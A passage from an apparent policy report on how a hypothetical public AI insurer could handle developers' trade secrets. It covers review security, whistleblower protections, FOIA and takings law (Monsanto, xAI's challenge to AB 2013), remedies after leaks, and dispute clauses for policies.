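**On-site review** best suits information about security flaws and training methods, because a thief would gain most from it. The FRONTIER Act would already let developers set reasonable security rules for verification organisations. The main drawback is that the underwriter may have only a reviewer's notes if someone disputes the premium three years later. To reduce this problem, it could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each document its reviewers read, which would let it detect an altered copy. A fingerprint cannot recover a deleted file, so the policy should require the developer to keep every file the reviewers relied on.

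Developers may also want to withhold some evidence altogether. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from a trade association for banks and securities firms, recommends that in most cases regulators view sensitive material on systems the firm controls. Its list of sensitive material includes AI models, data sources and validation records. But it also recommends that firms withhold their most sensitive security information, including the results of red-team exercises, in which experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. An appendix limits this second recommendation to information that would pose significant operational risks if someone exploited it.

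An AI underwriter could not accept that exception, because red-team results are some of the best evidence of whether a thief could steal a model. In the earlier illustration, a developer with a good grade paid a premium of $28 million a year when reviews were right 19 times out of 20, and $52 million when they were right four times out of five. If withholding the red-team results caused that loss of accuracy, a careful developer would be four times as likely to get the wrong grade, and even with a good grade it would pay $24 million more a year.

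A total ban on copying would stop the underwriter from comparing developers. The underwriter could instead copy a short list of facts in a standard format, such as the number of comparable test runs and the names of shared suppliers, and leave the supporting documents with the developer. SIFMA suggests sending screenshots instead of editable files, because it is harder to extract data from screenshots. Screenshots would be inconvenient for an underwriter that needed to recalculate an error rate from thousands of test results, and it would be better to do that calculation on the developer's machines.

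**Need-to-know access and logs.** Separate teams for each developer would limit what one insider could steal, but nobody would notice if three developers relied on the same testing contractor. A small central team could see each developer's suppliers and incident types without seeing its training methods. Logs would help catch an employee who opened files unrelated to their work. If the developer hosts the files, however, it also controls the logs, so it could learn which weakness the reviewers were investigating and prepare its answers. An independent custodian could keep the detailed logs and show them to the developer only after the review, or sooner if someone suspected a leak.

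**Retention and destruction.** SIFMA recommends that a firm and its regulator agree in writing, before the firm sends any information, on where the regulator will store it, how long the regulator will keep it and how the regulator will dispose of it. A federal underwriter could not promise to destroy a file whenever a developer asked, because federal law lets agencies destroy records only under schedules approved by the National Archives. It would also have to keep any file that someone had requested under FOIA or that might be evidence in a lawsuit.

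How long the underwriter should keep a record depends on how long it might need it as evidence. The government can sometimes sue under the False Claims Act up to ten years after a false statement, so the underwriter should keep the developer's signed answers and its own reasons for setting the premium for that long. It has much less reason to keep a detailed map of a computer network that the developer has since replaced, so the archive schedule could let it destroy the map after a year.

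### Whistleblowing and the OpenAI dispute

Secrecy rules can also stop people from reporting danger. Suppose an employee of the underwriter discovers that managers gave a developer a good grade despite evidence that its monitoring had failed. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally protects federal employees who report illegality, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but it does not protect public disclosures that the law specifically prohibits.

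The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, an air marshal, had told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on some flights. The government argued that its regulations prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held that only a statute could remove his protection. If an AI underwriter's staff had the same protection, the underwriter's own secrecy regulations therefore could not remove it, but a secrecy statute might. An employee would be safer going to the inspector general, because the Act protects such reports even if the law forbids telling the public.

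Employees of federal contractors have similar protection when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or other listed officials, but the list does not include journalists. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a developer's own employees from liability under trade-secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

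These protections mostly do not cover conversations with private evaluators such as METR, because they are not government bodies. A dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

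The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not show who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who recklessly shares its secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But if other employees cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, they may become more cautious, and an underwriter would then get worse evidence.

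An insurance policy could make it clearer which disclosures are allowed. The developer would name the employees who may speak to the underwriter's reviewers, the subjects they may discuss and the secure channel they must use. It would promise not to punish anyone for a truthful answer within those limits, and the underwriter could raise the premium if the developer broke that promise. The promise would not protect an employee who sent model weights to a reviewer's personal email. Employees should also be able to contact the underwriter's inspector general without their employer's permission, because a developer that wanted to hide a danger could leave the people who knew about it off the list.

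## Resolving trade-secret disputes

A developer and a public underwriter can disagree about a trade secret before any leak occurs. The developer may refuse to hand over a document, or the underwriter may reject a claim that it is confidential or decide to release the document. The table covers these disputes, as well as leaks, for a hypothetical federal underwriter subject to FOIA.

| Dispute | Forum | Legal test | Usual remedy |
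|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to disclose | The policy's own dispute process; a federal district court if the underwriter has subpoena power | What the policy requires; for a subpoena, whether the demand is lawful, clear enough and reasonably relevant | A higher price or no cover; an order to comply, with limits on who sees the document |
| The underwriter rejects a confidentiality claim | An internal appeal, then a district court | The underwriter's own rule and Exemption 4 | Narrower redactions, return of the document or a fresh decision |
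| The underwriter is about to release a document | A district court, in a reverse-FOIA suit | Whether release would be unlawful or badly reasoned | An order blocking the release or sending the decision back |
| The secret has escaped | The Court of Federal Claims for contracts and takings; a district court for negligence and for suits against a rival | Breach of contract, taking of property, or fault under state law | Money from the government; damages and an injunction against the rival |

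A developer usually cannot withhold a subpoenaed document just because it is a trade secret. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that trade secrets have no absolute privilege, so judges usually require the owner to produce the document under a protective order.

The rejection of a confidentiality claim is hard to challenge in court, because judges generally wait until an agency's decision has a practical effect. If the underwriter decided that page 12 of a report was not confidential but had no plan to publish it, a judge would probably call a lawsuit premature. The NRC avoids this problem by giving a publication date with each refusal, so the company has a definite decision to challenge.

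### Stopping a release

The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA itself gives a submitter no right to sue to keep its information secret. Chrysler sold vehicles to the armed forces, so it had to file reports on the race and sex of its workforce. When a defence agency decided to release some of the reports under FOIA, Chrysler sued to stop it.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to, and that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act because it is a criminal statute. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside an agency's decision to release a record if the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. An agency in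 Washington therefore generally may not release a record that falls under Exemption 4 unless another law authorises it.

The judge normally considers only the evidence that the agency had when it made its decision. A developer that answered the underwriter's notice with a two-line objection could not usually make up for it later by giving the court a detailed statement from its chief scientist. The developer might also have only a week or two before the release date, so it would usually ask first for a temporary order blocking the release.

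While a developer sues to block the release of a document, a reporter could be suing in another court to obtain it. In *GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union* (1980), television makers had persuaded a Delaware court to block the release of accident reports that a consumer group was seeking through a court in Washington. The Supreme Court held that an agency does not improperly withhold a record when it is obeying another court's order, which gives a developer good reason to sue early.

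A developer that wins a reverse-FOIA suit keeps the document secret but receives no damages. If Congress has authorised the release, the developer will probably lose, but it can then argue that the government must pay for the information published.

### Monsanto's three periods

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. AI developers may have more reason than most companies to invoke it. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably does not protect model weights and that patents suit few of the improvements behind them. Developers therefore depend heavily on trade secrets, which lose legal protection once they become public.

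The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that cost more than $23.6 million to produce. A 1978 law allowed the agency to publish much of it and to use it when assessing other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether the agency would be taking Monsanto's property by publishing or using the data depended on what the government had promised when the company filed each document.

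Before October 1972, pesticide law did not guarantee confidentiality. The Court held that Monsanto could not reasonably have expected the agency to keep data submitted in that period confidential, so there was no taking. Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court replied that the Act is a criminal law governing officials and does not guarantee confidentiality to companies.

From October 1972 to September 1978, a company could mark data as a trade secret. The agency could not publish that data, or use it to assess a rival's application without the owner's consent. If the agency later did either in a way the earlier law had forbidden, it would be taking property and the government would have to pay the owner.

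From October 1978, companies knew that the agency could publish most safety data and, after a period of exclusive use, use it when assessing rivals' applications. The Court treated filing on these terms as a voluntary exchange, in which the company accepted the risk of disclosure in return for a licence to sell a pesticide. The exchange was not a taking as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

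The Court refused to block disclosure even of data from the middle period, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation afterwards. A federal AI underwriter could therefore publish a secret it had promised to keep, if Congress authorised the disclosure and taxpayers funded the compensation.

### One AI report under three promises

In this illustration, a public underwriter opens in 2028, when no secrecy law applies to it. From 2030, Congress forbids it to disclose trade secrets or use them for another company's benefit. In 2034, a new law allows it to share testing methods with every insured developer five years after it receives them. In 2040, the underwriter shares a technique for revealing a model's hidden abilities that it found in one developer's evaluation report.

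| When the developer filed the report | Promise at the time | Likely result in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | None | No taking |
| 2031 | Secrecy, and no use for others | A taking, so the government must pay |
| 2035 | Secrecy for five years | No taking, if filing was voluntary |

The technique and the harm are the same in every row. A developer that applied in 2029 would have taken a risk, and the 2030 law would not necessarily protect it. Congress should therefore state whether a new promise covers documents that the underwriter already holds.

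If filing in 2031 led to a taking, a court would still have to value the technique. Suppose five rivals would each have paid $4 million for a licence. The developer could then claim about $20 million, but the government might reply that the rivals would soon have discovered the technique themselves. A rival that needs two more weeks to reproduce the technique would pay much less for a licence than one that needs eight months.

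*Monsanto* also creates a problem for an insurer that never publishes anything. In the middle period, the agency could have taken the company's property just by using its data to assess a rival. A public insurer has to compare developers, and might use one company's incident records to estimate another's risk. If Congress copied the 1972 promise, ordinary underwriting could lead to repeated compensation claims. A safer promise would bar disclosure outside the programme and expressly allow the insurer to use the information internally to price any policy.

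### Whether optional insurance is a voluntary exchange

The government's best defence after 1978 was that Monsanto had chosen to file. Later courts have been less willing to accept that argument when a company's only alternative is to leave the market.

Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck down that part of the law. Musser calls it the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication would destroy the whole property right, which was enough by itself to make it a taking. The other applied the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs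 the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. That judge did not consider permission to keep selling cigarettes in Massachusetts a valuable benefit like the one Monsanto had received.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) narrowed the government's defence further. Federal rules required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government in some years, and the Horne family refused. The government argued that growers who disliked the rule could sell their grapes for another use. The Supreme Court held that the government cannot treat ordinary commerce as a special benefit and make people give up property in return for it. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because that case concerned hazardous pesticides, and raisins are not dangerous.

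Optional AI insurance looks more like Monsanto's licence than the Hornes' raisin sales. Nobody has a constitutional right to have taxpayers cover a $20 billion loss, and a developer that dislikes the terms can operate uninsured. Courts usually ask whether the law forces a company to accept an offer, not whether refusing would be expensive. The lack of an equivalent private policy therefore probably doesn't make the public one compulsory, and it is the reason a public insurer is needed.

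Recent cases on Medicare drug prices support that view. Drug companies argued that they could not realistically leave a programme that buys so many of their products, but federal appeals courts in Philadelphia and New York held in 2025 that the companies took part voluntarily. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear six companies' appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drug Companies Spurned by Supreme Court on Price Negotiation Law* (2026). The Court gave no reasons, so its refusal does not settle the question.

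The argument weakens if Congress requires developers to buy the insurance. A developer would then have to give up secrets in exchange for permission to operate, and the government would have to show that frontier models are more like pesticides than raisins. It would have a reasonable case, since the insurance exists because these models might cause a disaster. The argument also weakens if the insurance is legally optional but a separate rule bars uninsured developers from selling to hospitals or federal agencies.

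Whether a disclosure requirement is a taking also depends on what the policy demands. Letting a few reviewers read a training method in confidence keeps it secret, so it is hard to call that a taking. Requiring the developer to accept later publication is legally riskier. Musser reports that some scholars think the government can avoid a taking by declining to promise secrecy, while others argue that forcing a company to surrender its property rights to get a licence is an unconstitutional condition. An underwriter would face less legal risk if it asked only for evidence that affects the price, which it should do anyway.

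Timing can also limit how much choice a developer really has. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that companies cannot opt out of a disclosure duty attached to products they have already released. An insurer would create the same problem if it changed its secrecy rules during a policy. It could instead apply new terms at the next renewal, when the developer can refuse them, and keep earlier files under the old terms.

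### The Oregon ruling

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain certain price increases. The state can publish their explanations, including any trade secrets if it decides the public interest requires it. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, written for an advocacy group that supports the drug companies, Morgan (2026) compares the effect to corporate espionage.

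The court applied the *Penn Central* test and held that companies in such a heavily regulated industry could not reasonably expect the information to stay secret. It also found that the drug companies' trade association, which had challenged the law as a whole, had not shown that disclosure would destroy the value of every secret. A company might therefore do better by suing over a single secret.

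Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked the Supreme Court to hear the drug companies' appeal. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning conflicts with *Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court protected Monsanto's expectations even though the government had regulated pesticides for decades. But the Court protected those expectations only for data that Monsanto filed while an explicit promise was in force. Monsanto lost its claim for the earlier period, when there was no promise. The brief is more persuasive when it objects that almost any industry could count as heavily regulated, which would leave few companies with a claim.

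The Supreme Court has not decided whether to take the case. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views, which Morgan says it does for about a dozen petitions each term. The government appears not to have replied by early December. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one question in the petition is whether companies in highly regulated industries can never have reasonable expectations about their trade secrets.

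Neither the Oregon nor the Massachusetts ruling would control a claim against a federal underwriter. Takings claims against the United States for more than $10,000 normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which follows the Supreme Court and a different appeals court, the Federal Circuit. The two rulings would matter much more in a claim against a state insurer.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

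The same argument has arisen in AI over California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of datasets, the number of data points and whether the data includes personal information. According to Hattingh, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

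xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. It argued that fuller compliance would take its trade secrets, that the law unconstitutionally forced it to speak, and that the requirements were too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued.

According to PPC Land's (2026) account of the order, Bernal accepted that xAI could sue, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement, and that datasets might be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the free-speech claim would succeed, but xAI needed to show that success was likely.

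xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, that the lower-court case is on hold and that the duty to publish remains in force. Bernal's order is therefore the latest ruling on xAI's claims, and it decided only whether to grant temporary relief. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

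The takings claim looks weak on the current record. Hattingh notes that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries. But xAI argues in its reply brief that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. That could be true of a source nobody else has thought of using, and xAI would have a better case if it identified one to the judge under seal.

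A public underwriter would ask for far more detail than AB 2013 does but would not need to publish most of it. Even so, xAI's difficulty is another reason to make developers explain, for each passage, how disclosure would harm them. They could file that explanation under seal.

### What a developer can recover after a leak

A developer whose trade secret has gotten out has several possible claims against the United States. Which one fits depends on how that happened, and all of them have gaps.

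**Takings and contract claims.** The Tucker Act lets people sue the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims for a taking or a breach of contract, normally within six years. A taking generally requires an authorised act of government. If the underwriter lawfully publishes a training method that it promised to keep secret, the developer may have a strong claim. If an employee secretly sells the method to a rival, the takings claim will probably fail because nobody authorised the sale.

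A contract can fill that gap, because a developer whose insurance policy promises confidentiality can sue for breach without proving a taking. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held the Air Force liable for breaking a research agreement by disclosing a company's proprietary information. The promise must come from an official with authority to make it, so a reviewer's assurance at a meeting probably wouldn't bind the government. The policy should also make the insurer responsible for leaks by its contractors and reinsurers.

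**Negligence claims.** The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over the negligent or wrongful acts of federal employees if state law would make a private person liable for the same conduct. Before suing, the developer must send the agency a claim for a specific sum within two years. The developer can sue in a district court if the agency denies the claim or does not decide within six months.

The Act excludes decisions that involve an official's policy judgement, but that exclusion does not cover every leak. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had posted on its website secrets about how the company made a thyroid medicine. The D.C. Circuit let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets when the law forbids it. A developer would find it harder to sue over a hack, because the government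 could argue that deciding how much to spend on computer security is a policy judgement. The Act also excludes the acts of independent contractors, and it probably would not cover an employee who sold secrets for private gain.

**Claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.** The Act, which also protects whistleblowers, lets the owner of a trade secret sue whoever misappropriated it, but it does not waive the federal government's immunity from such suits. The developer could sue the dishonest employee or a rival that knowingly received the secret. A court could bar the rival from using the secret, award damages, and double them for wilful and malicious conduct.

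A leak needs a quick response even if it was accidental. A rival that learns a secret by mistake can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, about the mistake before it materially changes its position. For example, if the underwriter emails one developer's evaluation to another, the underwriter should tell the recipient immediately, before the recipient builds the method into its next model. Once the secret is on a public website, most people who read it will have done nothing wrong, and the developer may have only its claim against the government.

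A developer can also lose a claim by filing suits in the wrong order. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot hear a case while a suit based on the same facts is pending in another court. A developer that first sued the government for negligence in a district court could be unable to sue for breach of contract until that case ended, and the six-year limit might have passed by then.

### Dispute clauses for an insurance policy

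Most disagreements would be cheaper to settle under the policy than in court. There is a precedent in *Monsanto*, where the law required arbitration of disputes over payment for a rival's use of data before anyone could claim compensation in court. Musser thinks such a system makes courts less likely to strike down a whole disclosure law or second-guess the compensation. The table compares clauses that a hypothetical underwriter could adopt.

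| Clause | What it would settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | Whether the underwriter needs a document, and in what form | Few qualified people have no ties to a developer |
| Sealed review | Whether a passage contains a real secret | Outsiders cannot check the reasoning |
| Deadlines | Delay by either side | A rushed expert may miss something |
| Agreed damages | The cost of a leak | The sum may be far too low or too high |
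| Suspension of cover | Refusal to cooperate | Victims may lose protection |

A neutral expert could decide most disputes about access. Suppose a developer offers a summary of its training method and the underwriter wants the full description. The expert could read both in private and decide whether the missing detail might change the premium. The parties should choose a panel of experts when the policy starts, because once a dispute begins, each side will want an expert who favors it.

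The expert's decision could not bind a reporter who had requested the document under FOIA, since the reporter never agreed to the process. The underwriter could still use the decision to help explain to a judge why it had withheld a passage. If the expert could award money, federal law would require the parties to set a maximum award in advance.

**Deadlines** would stop either side from winning by delay. The developer could have three days to object to a request and list the disputed passages under seal. The underwriter would receive everything else immediately, and the expert would have to decide within 15 days of the objection. The FRONTIER Act would give an official 30 days to review a redaction, which is reasonable for a published report but slow for an insurer whose evidence can go out of date within weeks. A dispute should never delay the underwriter's warning to a safety official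 about an imminent danger.

**Agreed damages** would spare the developer from describing its secret in a lawsuit to prove what it was worth. The policy might set $10 million for a leaked training method and $1 million for a customer list. Courts enforce such sums if they reasonably estimate a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if they are a punishment. Federal officials generally cannot promise unlimited payments without authority from Congress, so the statute would need to cap the total and provide the money. No payment should be due when a court orders disclosure under FOIA, because the underwriter would then have a financial reason to fight every request.

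An agreed payment of $10 million would be poor compensation for a method worth $500 million. A developer with a secret that valuable should insist on showing it only on its own premises and keep its right to sue a rival that receives it. Agreed payments are better suited to ordinary commercial files, where a lawsuit could cost more than the secret is worth.

**Suspending cover** is the most dangerous of these clauses. It puts pressure on a developer that is hiding evidence, but it also removes protection from people outside the dispute. It does the most harm when the developer is dangerous. In the earlier illustration, the careless developer has a 0.9 per cent annual chance of causing a $20 billion loss, so suspending its cover for 15 days would leave about $7.4 million in expected losses uninsured. For the careful developer, the figure would be about $800,000.

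A better clause would keep the policy in force at the highest price while the dispute continues. The careful developer would pay at a rate of $180 million a year instead of $20 million, or about $6.6 million more over 15 days. If the expert decided that the underwriter had asked for too much information, the developer would get the difference back with interest. If the developer lost and still refused to disclose the information, it would keep paying the highest price, and the underwriter could decline to renew the policy.

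The underwriter might reasonably suspend cover for a model that the developer had not yet released, because nobody would depend on it yet. But if the law required insurance before release, the suspension would keep the model off the market. The developer would then need quick access to a judge, because the underwriter would in effect be deciding whether the developer could do business.
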